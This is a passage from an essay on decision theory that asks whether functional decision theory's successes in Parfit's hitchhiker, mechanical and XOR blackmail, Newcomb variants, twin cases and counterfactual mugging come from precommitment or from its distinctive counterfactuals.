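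Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that they define subjunctive dependence by what a system computes or models, not by what benefits the agent. Levinstein and Soares kept to that definition in the case of the despot and the shaky hand, even though agents who shoot may do worse on average. This counts against the charge that defenders of FDT always draw the graph to get the results they want. But the definition settles the graph only when the story states that two agents run the same function or that a predictor has modelled the agent. To rebut the charge in general, defenders would need a method for drawing the graph without knowing the payoffs or which commitments would have been beneficial, and they still lack one.

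## The case that precommitment does the work

Explaining FDT's success by precommitment doesn't require a method for drawing the graph. On this account, FDT agents do well because they act as they would have committed themselves to act before the scan, and followers of any decision theory can see why such a commitment is useful. FDT's unusual counterfactuals would then be just a complicated way of working out which commitment would have been best.

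This account fits two problems particularly well. In both, CDT and EDT agents do badly and would pay to bind themselves in advance.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit came up with the first. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. To the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she reaches the city, should she pay?

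A CDT agent doesn't pay, because she is already safe and paying gets her nothing more. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows that she is safe, so learning that she was also $1,000 poorer would only be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly say that she will pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays. The expected losses are:

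- Someone who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Someone who wouldn't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

A CDT agent in the desert would therefore give up to $979,010 for a reliable way to bind herself to paying the driver. The driver's judgment of her honesty corresponds to the scan, and she knows about it beforehand. If she bound herself, her promise would be honest, so the driver would give her the ride.

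Yudkowsky and Soares say that Parfit's hitchhiker is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The driver rescues the agent if she would give up $1,000 on reaching the city, and the predictor fills box B if she would give up $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Yet some philosophers think that the agent should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing misleads them, because we picture the money left behind in the box problem but picture dying of thirst in the hitchhiker problem, where refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life.

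The precommitment account suggests a different reason for the two reactions. The hitchhiker has told the driver that she will pay, which is something like a commitment, whereas the agent in front of the boxes has usually promised nothing. If people are responding to this difference, their intuitions are about commitment and give little evidence about functions. It's hard to be sure, because many people would pay the driver out of gratitude, and an agent who values repaying a debt has a reason to pay under CDT too.

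### Mechanical blackmail

In the second problem, from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will send the agent a letter and then publish the information unless the agent pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, and she doesn't want to lose $1,000,000 herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

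CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter pay, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee that they will pay, and so blackmails them. An FDT agent reasons that if she refused, the blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never run the program. She therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly does not blackmail her.

Now suppose that the blackmailer sometimes wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she always blackmails people who really would pay, which gives these expected losses:

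| Policy | How often the letter comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Always | $1,000 |
| Refuse | With probability *e*, the error rate | *e* × $1,000,000 |

Refusing is the better policy while *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, a refuser expects to lose $900, so an FDT agent refuses. She does so even with the letter in her hand, when she knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that refusing will cost her the full $1,000,000. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she should pay, but at that rate a refuser expects to lose only $110. It is presumably a misprint for 0.11%, which gives $1,100.) If the blackmailer also overlooks payers at the same rate, the threshold falls only slightly, to about 0.0999%.

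A CDT agent who could bind herself to refuse, before the blackmailer studied her, would stop wanting to do so at exactly the same error rate at which an FDT agent stops refusing. We should expect this match if FDT agents are carrying out the commitments that would have been best. The match doesn't prove that they are, because someone who thinks the forecast depends on the agent's decision function would do the same calculation. But an agent can find the right policy in both problems by ordinary causal reasoning, if she does it early enough.

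### From binding to acting as if bound

A hitchhiker who signs an enforceable contract in the desert has done something that changes her situation in the city. A hitchhiker who simply pays when she gets there may have done nothing of the kind. To get from the advice to bind oneself to the advice to pay anyway, one needs up to three claims:

1. **Binding is best.** Before the scan, an agent does best by binding herself.
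2. **Resolve is enough.** She can bind herself just by making up her mind, without a contract or a change to her code.
3. **Act as if bound.** She should do what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never bound herself.

Hardly anyone denies that binding is best, and it also helps in problems without predictors. Meacham discusses a case from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave Eden, which is worth −10 to her. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by accepting each one, whatever she does about the others. She therefore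 accepts them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after the first hundred, she would have nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame standard decision theory for Eve's fate. They say that rational agents who can't bind themselves are open to exploitation in some situations, and that lacking this ability isn't a failure of rationality. Meacham generalizes their position into a "Binding Principle", under which a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. A defender of CDT could use this principle to explain away both the hitchhiker and the blackmail cases, arguing that FDT agents do better only because they behave as if they could bind themselves.

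Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it with an older one about "mixed acts", in which an agent leaves her choice to chance, and thinks both have similar faults. The principle does seem an odd excuse, since a theory of choice should also give good advice to people who can't bind themselves. Meacham also points out that binding can't help a CDT agent if the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born.

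The claim that resolve is enough is much more controversial. Meacham distinguishes two kinds of binding. In the first, the agent has an extra act available that takes her straight to the outcome of whatever plan she picks. In the second, she has the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. He argues that willpower gives a strict follower of CDT or EDT no advantage, because she would have carried out a plan that agrees with her theory anyway, and if she carries out one that doesn't, she no longer follows the theory. This is partly a matter of definition. A real person might still manage to resolve to pay the driver, but she would stop being a CDT agent when she paid.

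Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which you win money for intending at midnight to drink a toxin the next day, suggests that the difficulty is deeper. Kavka ruled out hypnosis and side bets, so you have to form the intention by deciding to drink. The obstacle is as follows:

1. By noon, when you are due to drink, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking will only make you ill.
2. So you will have no reason to drink, and if you are rational you won't.
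3. You can work this out before midnight.
4. You can't intend to do something that you are sure you won't do.
5. So you can't form the intention, however much you want the money.

The hitchhiker has the same problem, with the driver in place of the scanner. She can't make herself mean her promise just by wanting the benefits, because she knows she'll have no reason to keep it.

People who think that a rational agent can be resolute usually attack step 2, which assumes that having decided to drink gives you no reason to drink. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) holds that decisions have rational authority over what we do later. On his view, an agent who acts on an earlier decision is still in rational control, and the decision hasn't set off a mechanism that controls her. Schwarz, by contrast, pictures a bound agent as an automaton.

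Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys several arguments for the same conclusion. Some rest on the idea that it often makes sense not to reconsider a settled question. A hitchhiker who didn't reconsider would pay without asking whether she could keep the money, but the chance to save $1,000 is the sort of thing that makes people reconsider. Other arguments concern ways of deliberating instead of single acts. On these, an agent should follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it goes against her current preferences.

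Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, published in 1990, is one of the best-known defences of resolve. He contrasts a resolute chooser with a sophisticated one, who predicts what she will want later and picks the best plan she expects to carry out. In the desert, a sophisticated chooser doesn't expect herself to pay, so she needs an outside device to make her pay. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and follows it because she adopted it. She gets the ride without spending anything on a device.

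Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice seems compelling from one perspective but has to guide action from another. In the desert, the hitchhiker compares whole plans and can see that the best one includes paying. In the city, she compares only the actions still open to her, and the benefit of having had the plan is the same whether or not she pays. McClennen would say that she shouldn't assess those actions without regard to her earlier plan. Since they disagree about whether she may ignore that plan, its appeal in the desert can't settle the dispute.

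David Gauthier first argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He later narrowed this claim, arguing that an agent should carry out a plan only if she can expect to do better by continuing with it than she would have done had she never adopted it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, since being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying. The plan to drink the toxin passes too, because the money is worth more to the drinker than avoiding a short illness.

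In mechanical blackmail, by contrast, an agent who planned to refuse loses $1,000,000 if the blackmailer sends the letter by mistake and she carries out her plan. Without the plan, she would have lost only $1,000. Under Gauthier's test, she should apparently pay once the letter arrives, and a blackmailer who knew this would expect her to pay. FDT does not apply this test, so the two views differ even though both can recommend paying the driver.

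Gauthier and McClennen both defend following a plan that the agent actually adopted. In Meacham's cohesive decision theory, the agent does what she would have bound herself to do, even if she never adopted a plan or had a chance to bind herself. Meacham defines this binding in terms of a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an available act to every decision problem, meaning every combination of beliefs, utilities and options. Roughly, the agent works out which strategy she would have bound herself to before her evidence came in, then performs the act it assigns to her present problem. The theory has causal and evidential versions, which differ in how she assesses the strategies.

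| | Binding is best | Resolve is enough | Act as if bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne | Yes | No, binding is an extra option | No |
| Kavka | Yes | No | No |
| McClennen | Yes | Yes | Only if she adopted the plan |
| Gauthier | Yes | Yes | Only if she adopted the plan and still gains from having it |
| Meacham's cohesive theory | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Not needed | Yes |

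### The arguments for acting as if bound

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own arguments for acting as if bound when they discuss the transparent boxes. The argument from precommitment runs:

1. With enough notice, CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to taking only box B on seeing it full.
2. If it is rational to precommit to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had precommitted to it.
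3. So it is rational to take only box B.

They support premise 2 by saying that the action is what matters in practice, and that agents who predictably act this way tend to get rich. They also complain that precommitment takes foresight and can require substantial resources, so a theory that depends on improvising it is clumsy.

A causal theorist can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. The reason to precommit is that it affects the scan, and acting as though one had precommitted can't affect a scan that is already over. The word "predictably" obscures this difference. It is good to be predictable in this way when the predictor looks, but by the time the agent chooses in front of the boxes, her choice can't change what the predictor saw. The complaint about cost shows at most that having the right disposition without paying for it would be better, as McClennen's resolute choosers do.

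The argument is awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares even if it succeeds, because it doesn't rely on subjunctive dependence. On this argument, the right act is the one a CDT or EDT agent would have bound herself to perform, and someone who accepted that could take one box for that reason alone.

Their argument from the value of information starts from a standard result in economics: a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, because she can still do whatever she would have done without it. But an EDT agent who is about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If the predictor forecasts what she will do without seeing box B, she is back in the ordinary Newcomb problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. If she can see the contents, she expects about $11,000. An FDT agent would not want the blindfold. She expects $10 more if she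 can see, because she can then take the $1,000 when the predictor has wrongly left box B empty.

The economists' result assumes that the world stays the same whether or not the agent receives the information. The predictor breaks this assumption by responding to what the agent would do with the information. Seeing the boxes harms the EDT agent only because the predictor knows how she would react. The blindfold prevents that reaction, so wearing it is a way of binding herself. An agent who feared blackmail could similarly arrange for letters never to reach her, and a blackmailer who knew this would have no reason to run the program.

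So the argument from the value of information largely repeats the argument from precommitment. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to agreeing, since they say FDT handles information well as a side effect of acting as one would have precommitted to act. The blindfold example also works only against EDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect an agent who follows a correct theory to endorse using it. A CDT agent who could rewrite herself would instead stop using CDT in future problems with predictors, while still using it in those already under way. Yudkowsky and Soares report that causal theorists such as Burgess and Joyce accept this inconsistency as rational.

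Meacham agrees that self-endorsement is desirable, but not in every case. Suppose someone knows a coin landed heads but expects to forget before she can bet. She would do better with a rule of always betting on heads than with a sensible rule applied to her faulty memory. An alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar might do best to go there and not drink, but she should stay home if she expects to give in. The theory isn't at fault in either case. Meacham excludes such cases and finds that EDT still doesn't endorse itself with the transparent boxes, and neither does CDT with Satan's apple. Both would endorse themselves if the agent could bind herself, because she would choose whatever strategy her theory ranked highest. The self-endorsement test therefore counts against CDT and EDT only when agents can't bind themselves.

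Yudkowsky and Soares say these arguments get their force from utility. If people got more of what they wanted by binding or blindfolding themselves, that would be a good reason to endorse those practices. They say everyone in the debate could agree that hearing a beloved daughter follows FDT would be great news. It would be strange if parents had to hide books about the correct theory from their children in case the children believed them and did worse.

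A causal theorist can share the parents' wish without accepting FDT. She would want her daughter to have the right disposition before any predictor scans her, just as she would want a daughter lost in the desert to have a binding contract ready for the driver. This supports binding oneself in advance, which the causal theorist already thought best. It gives the daughter no new reason to pay once she is in the city, unless the right act is defined as the one the best disposition produces.

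### One general commitment

Elias Schmied's essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (undated, online by July 2026) turns the precommitment account into a practical proposal. Schmied proposes that readers make a single commitment now, to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to, instead of a separate commitment for each problem. Schmied calls this "the great commitment" and says that anyone who makes it becomes an FDT agent for all practical purposes. Decision theory would still study which choices are rational, while "commitment theory" would study what the commitment covers.

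The proposal has a clear advantage over cohesive decision theory. A hitchhiker who made the great commitment years ago has really bound herself to pay, even if she never thought about deserts. The proposal therefore doesn't have to claim that people should act as if bound when they aren't. The hitchhiker can even think that paying is irrational. Schmied describes her at the cash machine, wishing she could keep the money but unable to imagine doing so because of the kind of person she has become.

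This depends entirely on resolve. Schmied says that people often bind themselves by thinking, for example when they tell themselves in the evening to get up early. Brains are physical systems, and what we think now can change what we do later. He describes the great commitment as a lasting change in what feels like acting correctly, similar to loyalty to one's past self. He considers it an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment if it meant dying.

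Getting up early is a weak comparison to the toxin puzzle, because in the morning there is usually still some reason to get up, while someone with the toxin in front of her has only her earlier decision. Still, people do sometimes keep promises when nothing else favours it, and Kavka's argument applies to agents who act only on the reasons that remain when the time comes. If the commitment changes what an agent counts as a reason, the argument may not apply to her.

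Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, objected in a comment that the proposal concedes too much. He thinks settling what "rational" means matters more than making the recommendations easier to accept, partly because he has little idea what those recommendations are. Until we have ruled out the more elegant view that we should always do what is rational, he sees no reason to concede that we should force our future selves to be irrational. Schmied replied that he meant the framing mainly for conversations with sceptics, and that one could also treat commitment as a second part of rationality.

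Schmied doesn't think the framing ultimately works. He believes that followers of FDT are closer to the truth, and that anyone who tries to show that the costly act is itself the correct decision will run into metaphysical questions, such as whether alternative realities exist. In his summary of the series that includes the essay, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he treats commitment theory as a starting point and says the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments.

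Schmied calls the great commitment good by definition, but the definition doesn't determine what the commitment requires. One reader asked whether he had just precommitted to "always saying $9" in an ultimatum game over $10. In this game, one player proposes how to divide the money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. If both players commit to holding out for $9, they will never agree. To know whether holding out for $9 is a good commitment, a player has to know how the other's commitment would differ if hers did. Schmied accepts that an agent still needs the right counterfactuals to decide what to precommit to, especially when she faces someone similar but not identical to her. He treats this as a separate problem that belongs to the dispute between CDT and EDT.

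The date of the commitment matters too. A CDT agent who became son of CDT, the successor that honours only commitments that can still causally affect a prediction, would ignore any scan made before the change. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, because nobody has yet predicted them closely enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt FDT. It would matter a great deal to an agent who had already been copied.

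## Cases that separate commitment from counterfactuals

A case in which an agent first hears of a predictor after being scanned helps test the two explanations. If FDT agents succeed only by carrying out commitments, a CDT agent who can bind herself should match them when she hears of the problem before the scan and fall behind when she hears of it afterward. If FDT agents succeed because they reason correctly about what depends on their choices, their success shouldn't depend on whether anyone had a chance to commit.

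The cases need to vary separately what the agent sees before she chooses and whether she can commit in advance. An EDT agent takes one box when box B is opaque and both boxes when it is transparent, even if her opportunities to commit are the same in both cases.

### Four versions of Newcomb's problem

In the versions with notice, the agent hears about the problem on Monday, the predictor scans her on Tuesday, and she chooses on Wednesday. In the versions without notice, the predictor scans her secretly on Tuesday, and she first hears about the problem on Wednesday, in front of the boxes. Box B may be opaque or transparent in either case. If it is transparent, the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw it full. The payoffs are as usual, and the predictor is right 99% of the time.

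The plain CDT and EDT agents in the table cannot bind themselves. The "CDT with commitment" agent can bind herself, without penalty, as soon as she hears of a problem. An updateless EDT agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility given that she follows it, using her beliefs from before she looked at the boxes, and then carries it out.

| | Opaque, notice | Opaque, no notice | Transparent, notice | Transparent, no notice |
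|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 |
| CDT with commitment | One: $990,000 | Both: $11,000 | One if full: $990,010 | Both: $11,000 |
| EDT | One: $990,000 | One: $990,000 | Both: $11,000 | Both: $11,000 |
| Updateless EDT | One: $990,000 | One: $990,000 | One if full: $990,010 | One if full: $990,010 |
| FDT | One: $990,000 | One: $990,000 | One if full: $990,010 | One if full: $990,010 |

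With opaque boxes and notice, every agent except plain CDT does equally well, so this version can't tell us why FDT agents succeed.

Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are opaque and the agents get no notice before the prediction is made. A CDT agent who can bind herself to taking only box B declines to, because the box is already full or empty. She expects $979,000 less than the FDT agent. Neither agent has made a commitment, so commitment can't explain the difference.

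A defender of the precommitment explanation can reply that the FDT agent does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been warned earlier. But the defender then has to say when she would have bound herself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, mention a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. A CDT agent would refuse to bind herself at any time after that, so we would have to imagine her committing before she was born.

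Cooper and colleagues avoid the difficulty by using an evidential standard. They ask how much the agent can expect to get if she follows a given policy, and by that standard taking one box is best no matter when the scan took place. The precommitment explanation can use this standard too, but it then relies on a link between policy and prediction that the agent can't influence causally, and it was supposed to work without such links.

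When the boxes are transparent and the agents have advance notice, CDT with commitment does well and EDT without it does badly. The EDT agent would do just as well if she could bind herself, and she would have until she sees the boxes to do it, whereas the CDT agent must bind herself before the scan. Suppose both agents hear about the transparent boxes after the scan but before they look. The CDT agent refuses to bind herself because it is too late to affect the prediction. The EDT agent accepts because her binding would be good evidence that box B is full.

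With transparent boxes and no notice, only the updateless EDT agent and the FDT agent leave the $1,000 behind. They need to disregard what they have seen, and they also need the prediction to vary with their policy although the scan is over. FDT gets the second ingredient from subjunctive dependence and updateless EDT gets it from ordinary correlation, so their equal payoffs give no reason to prefer either source. (Updateless CDT would also take one box here, by choosing as if the scan were still to come.)

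### Son of CDT

A CDT agent could rewrite herself once to deal with all the problems, instead of waiting for notice of each one, and so become son of CDT.

Suppose an agent rewrites her own decision rules on Tuesday, choosing each rule by what it would cause. One predictor scanned her on Monday, another will scan her on Wednesday, and on Friday each will offer her a pair of boxes, with box B opaque. A rule of taking only box B from the Wednesday predictor will show up in that predictor's scan and make it likely that the box contains the million. The same rule for the Monday predictor comes too late to affect the scan, so it would only lose her $1,000.

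| Scan | Son of CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, before the rewriting | Both boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,000 |
| Wednesday, after the rewriting | One box: $990,000 | One box: $990,000 |

On Friday she treats two identical-looking pairs of boxes in opposite ways because of the dates of the scans. To a causal theorist, the date is what matters, because it determines whether her rewriting had any influence on the box. The difference in treatment looks arbitrary to someone who cares only about how well each predictor knows her.

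The FDT column assumes that the agent already followed FDT on Monday, or that the Monday predictor could foresee her conversion. If a CDT agent adopted FDT on Tuesday because of an event nobody could have predicted, she would probably find the Monday predictor's box B empty and get nothing, having left the other $1,000 behind. This is why a CDT agent doesn't turn herself into an FDT agent. Schmied refers to a "famous" argument that agents who don't follow FDT would modify themselves until they did. The argument proves less for CDT agents, because the successor they would choose would still take both boxes from any predictor who had scanned them before the change.

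If FDT's success came entirely from real commitments with causal effects, FDT would amount to Son of CDT. The two agents do equally well when the scan happens after the rewriting, so precommitment is enough to explain FDT's success there. When the scan happens earlier, FDT gets $979,000 more than Son of CDT, and precommitment cannot explain the difference.

### Twins who are already separate

Twin cases are a cleaner test than predictor cases because neither player forecasts anything. Like the program that could rewrite itself, a CDT agent would bind herself to cooperate before a copier duplicated her. She would pay up to $999,000 to do so, the difference between her payoffs from joint cooperation and joint defection.

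If the offer comes only after the copying, she declines it even if it's free, because binding herself can't affect what happens in the other room. Her twin declines too, and both defect, so giving them a way to commit makes no difference.

Commitment can explain why copies cooperate if the original committed to cooperating before she was copied, but not why an FDT agent cooperates with a twin who is already separate.

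Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT that if we could change one agent's code after the copying, we should make it defect. An outside edit to one copy doesn't affect the other, so CDT is right to hold the twin's act fixed in that case. But when the copies themselves decide whether to rewrite their code, the reasoning that leads one to do it also leads the other to do it. A CDT agent misses this connection because she treats her own decision as if it were an outside edit.

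Becoming updateless doesn't help her either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if an agent and its twin each choose once, without observing anything first, updatelessness can't affect the agent's choice, because there is no observation to disregard.

The advice to do what you would have bound yourself to do gives opposite answers depending on how an agent evaluates the imagined commitment. A CDT agent would have refused, at any time after the copying, to bind herself to cooperate. If her twin came to reason like her independently, there was no copying, and so no earlier time at which she would have agreed. An EDT agent would have agreed at any time, because binding herself would be evidence that her twin was doing the same. An agent therefore needs a theory of what depends on her choice before she can apply the advice.

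Schmied came to a similar view while discussing his own essay. He had thought that, for people, the date of a commitment mattered only for cooperation with distant agents who reason as they do. When a reader questioned this, he agreed that the date doesn't matter there either, since such cooperation depends on having the right counterfactuals. He also noted that ordinary EDT can already handle it.

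The separate twin case is the clearest evidence that commitment alone can't explain everything FDT agents achieve. It is much weaker evidence for FDT's particular counterfactuals, because an EDT agent also cooperates with her twin, without using the idea of a shared function.

### XOR blackmail

EDT does well with the twin and the opaque boxes, which might suggest that an agent needs only correlations. XOR blackmail is a counterexample. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true, and also forecasts what the agent would do on receiving a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains that the predictor has sent it because exactly one of the following is true:

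- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
- There are termites, and the agent won't pay.

(In computing, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) Suppose the predictor is never wrong and 1% of such houses have termites.

| Policy on receiving the letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
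| Refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |

The policy of paying costs an extra 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 on average and protects no houses, because it only changes who gets the letter.

An EDT agent with the letter in her hand pays. She can be sure that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses only $1,000, and that if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. By this reasoning she would meet any demand below $1,000,000. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, a wealthy trading program faces a 0.4% risk of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter demands $100 million. A program that pays such demands loses $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

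She could point out that among people who get the letter, those who pay lose far less than those who refuse, but this is only because the predictor sends letters to payers whose houses are sound and to refusers whose houses are infested. The tickle defence, which helped her with the smoking lesion, doesn't help here because she pays even if she knows herself perfectly, as Yudkowsky and Soares note.

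An updateless EDT agent refuses because she compares the two policies using her beliefs from before the letter came, when the chance of termites was 1% under either policy. An ordinary EDT agent would also commit to refusing if she could do so before the letter arrived. One reader of Schmied's essay observed that the commitment only has to come before the letter, even if the termites are already there.

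CDT and FDT agents refuse as well. A CDT agent needs no commitment to do so, since paying can't remove termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two agents would still disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house has termites, the CDT agent says she would have received the same letter and lost another $1,000, which means an infallible predictor would have been wrong. The FDT agent says the letter would never have come.

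There are two ways to correct EDT's mistake. The agent can keep conditioning but choose a policy before she updates, or she can update on the letter but intervene on her choice instead of conditioning on it. MacDermott and colleagues think that an updateful version of FDT would intuitively disagree with EDT here, so it should refuse.

XOR blackmail is also a better test of EDT than Newcomb's problem, which David Lewis famously used to accuse EDT of "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that the charge is right but that Newcomb's problem doesn't establish it, since FDT and Meacham's cohesive decision theory also recommend taking one box. In XOR blackmail, EDT is the only theory compared here that recommends paying.

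Updateless EDT matches FDT in every case so far, but the predictor who goes by eye colour might separate them. A blue-eyed EDT agent who has seen her own eyes takes both boxes, because her choice can tell her nothing more about their colour. FDT also recommends both boxes. An updateless EDT agent, however, sets aside what she has seen, so a policy of taking one box might again seem to be evidence that her eyes aren't blue. She would then give up $1,000 for no benefit. This could happen only if eye colour and policy were correlated among agents who reason as she does, which is doubtful for the same reason as in the smoking lesion problem.

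### Counterfactual mugging

An agent who leaves $1,000 behind in front of transparent boxes still gets the million. In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2009, the agent gives up money and gets nothing in return. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if the predictor expected her to pay after tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent knows this when the predictor asks her for the $100.

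With a perfect predictor, the policies have these values before the toss:

- Pay after tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse after tails: $0

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected values are $4,900 for paying and $50 for refusing. Paying remains the better policy as long as the accuracy is above 50.5%.

CDT and EDT agents both refuse once they know the coin landed tails. Paying can't cause any benefit, and it would be evidence only that they were $100 poorer. FDT and updateless EDT agents pay because they still count the heads outcome. If a CDT agent had heard of the game before the predictor scanned her, she would have bound herself to pay. An EDT agent would have done so at any time before she learned how the coin fell.

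Precommitment fully accounts for this case when the agent has notice. It yields the same $4,950 and explains why paying seems so strange, since the agent is keeping a bargain after losing the coin toss. Gauthier's test is whether she still gains from having adopted the plan. After tails she would have been $100 better off without it, so by this test she should keep the money.

Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth decimal digit of pi instead of a coin, with odd in place of tails and even in place of heads. An agent who can't calculate the digit gives each possibility a probability of one half, so a commitment to pay is again worth $4,950 to her. Then she learns that the digit is odd. Unlike a coin landing heads, an even digit was never possible, so she could not have won the $10,000. But this doesn't affect the value of her commitment, which depended on her ignorance and not on what was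 possible.

Now suppose the agent has always known the digit, perhaps because her programmers stored it in her memory. At every moment of her existence, a commitment to pay would have been worth −$100 to her. She never had a reason to make one, so precommitment gives her no reason to pay.

FDT's counterfactuals don't give her a reason to pay either. An FDT agent supposes that her own function returns "pay" or "refuse", and neither supposition changes the digit of pi. To count the $10,000, she would also have to treat the digit as possibly even. Whether she does so depends on the probability distribution she starts from, which FDT's usual formula doesn't specify. If that distribution makes the digit certainly odd, she refuses. If it gives odd and even equal probability, she pays, but then someone has to explain why she should reason as if she didn't know the digit, when she was never ignorant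 of it.

Schmied uses a version with a deterministic coin to criticise William MacAskill's "global CDT", which applies causal standards to dispositions and rules as well as to single acts. According to Schmied, the proposal fails because heads was never a real possibility, so an agent who has learned that the coin landed tails leaves heads out even when she evaluates her whole disposition. To approve of paying, she has to evaluate the disposition by what she believed before she learned the result. The same is true of an ordinary chance coin once she has updated on the result, so updating seems to matter more here than determinism.

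### An agent who may be the prediction

The table of Newcomb variants assumes that each agent knows she is facing the real boxes. But a predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent, and if the simulation is detailed enough, she can't tell whether she is in it. This would give a CDT agent a causal reason to take one box, even without notice or commitment.

Cooper and colleagues set out the calculation, which several earlier writers had suggested. The agent gives a probability of one half to being the simulation. If she is, then taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If she is the real agent, then taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by

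0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these payoffs, she should take one box as long as her probability of being the simulation is above about 0.1%.

This explanation differs from FDT's, although in both the prediction can depend on what the agent decides. An FDT agent treats a single output as determining both her act and the prediction. The CDT agent in this calculation believes she controls either the real choice or the prediction, but not both, and weighs the two possibilities.

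With a less reliable predictor, she has to decide how likely she is to be each possible copy of herself. Cooper and colleagues model a predictor with 75% accuracy using a coin toss. After heads, the predictor fills the box at random. After tails, it runs a simulation of the agent and follows the simulation's choice. There is therefore one agent after heads and two after tails. On the "halfing" view, the probability of tails stays at one half, so the agent has a 1/4 chance of being the simulation. On the "thirding" view, the three possible positions are equally likely, so her chance is 1/3. Taking one box is better by $249,250 under halfing and by about $332,667 under thirding.

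The same idea works for counterfactual mugging with a coin. Suppose that after heads, the predictor simulates the agent being told that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" might then be the real one after tails or the simulated one after heads. If she thinks these are equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 to her as a CDT agent, which is $4,950 again. With a digit of pi, an agent can think she may be the simulation for the even case only if she isn't sure of her arithmetic. The predictor would have to make the simulated agent's calculation come out wrong while leaving the rest of her reasoning intact, and it isn't clear what that would involve.

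The argument also works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money, since she won't be spending any herself. And a predictor might not run a simulation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even then the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, because it will match her behaviour exactly and only such functional properties matter to who she might be. That may be right, but it relies on a notion of functional sameness much like the one FDT needs, which FDT's critics find unclear.

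We can exclude this explanation by stipulating that the predictor proves a theorem about the agent's code without running it, and that the agent is certain she is real. A CDT agent who accepts this goes back to taking both boxes, while an FDT agent still takes one. If the story doesn't specify how the predictor works, the success of one-boxers who had no advance notice doesn't show that anyone needs logical counterfactuals.

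Cooper and colleagues ask how far an agent's beliefs about its location can lead CDT to follow the policy that is best in advance. They test whether that policy is ratifiable, meaning that a CDT agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to do anything else. They prove that the best policy is ratifiable in a wide range of problems if the agent uses a generalised form of thirding, but worse policies can be ratifiable too.

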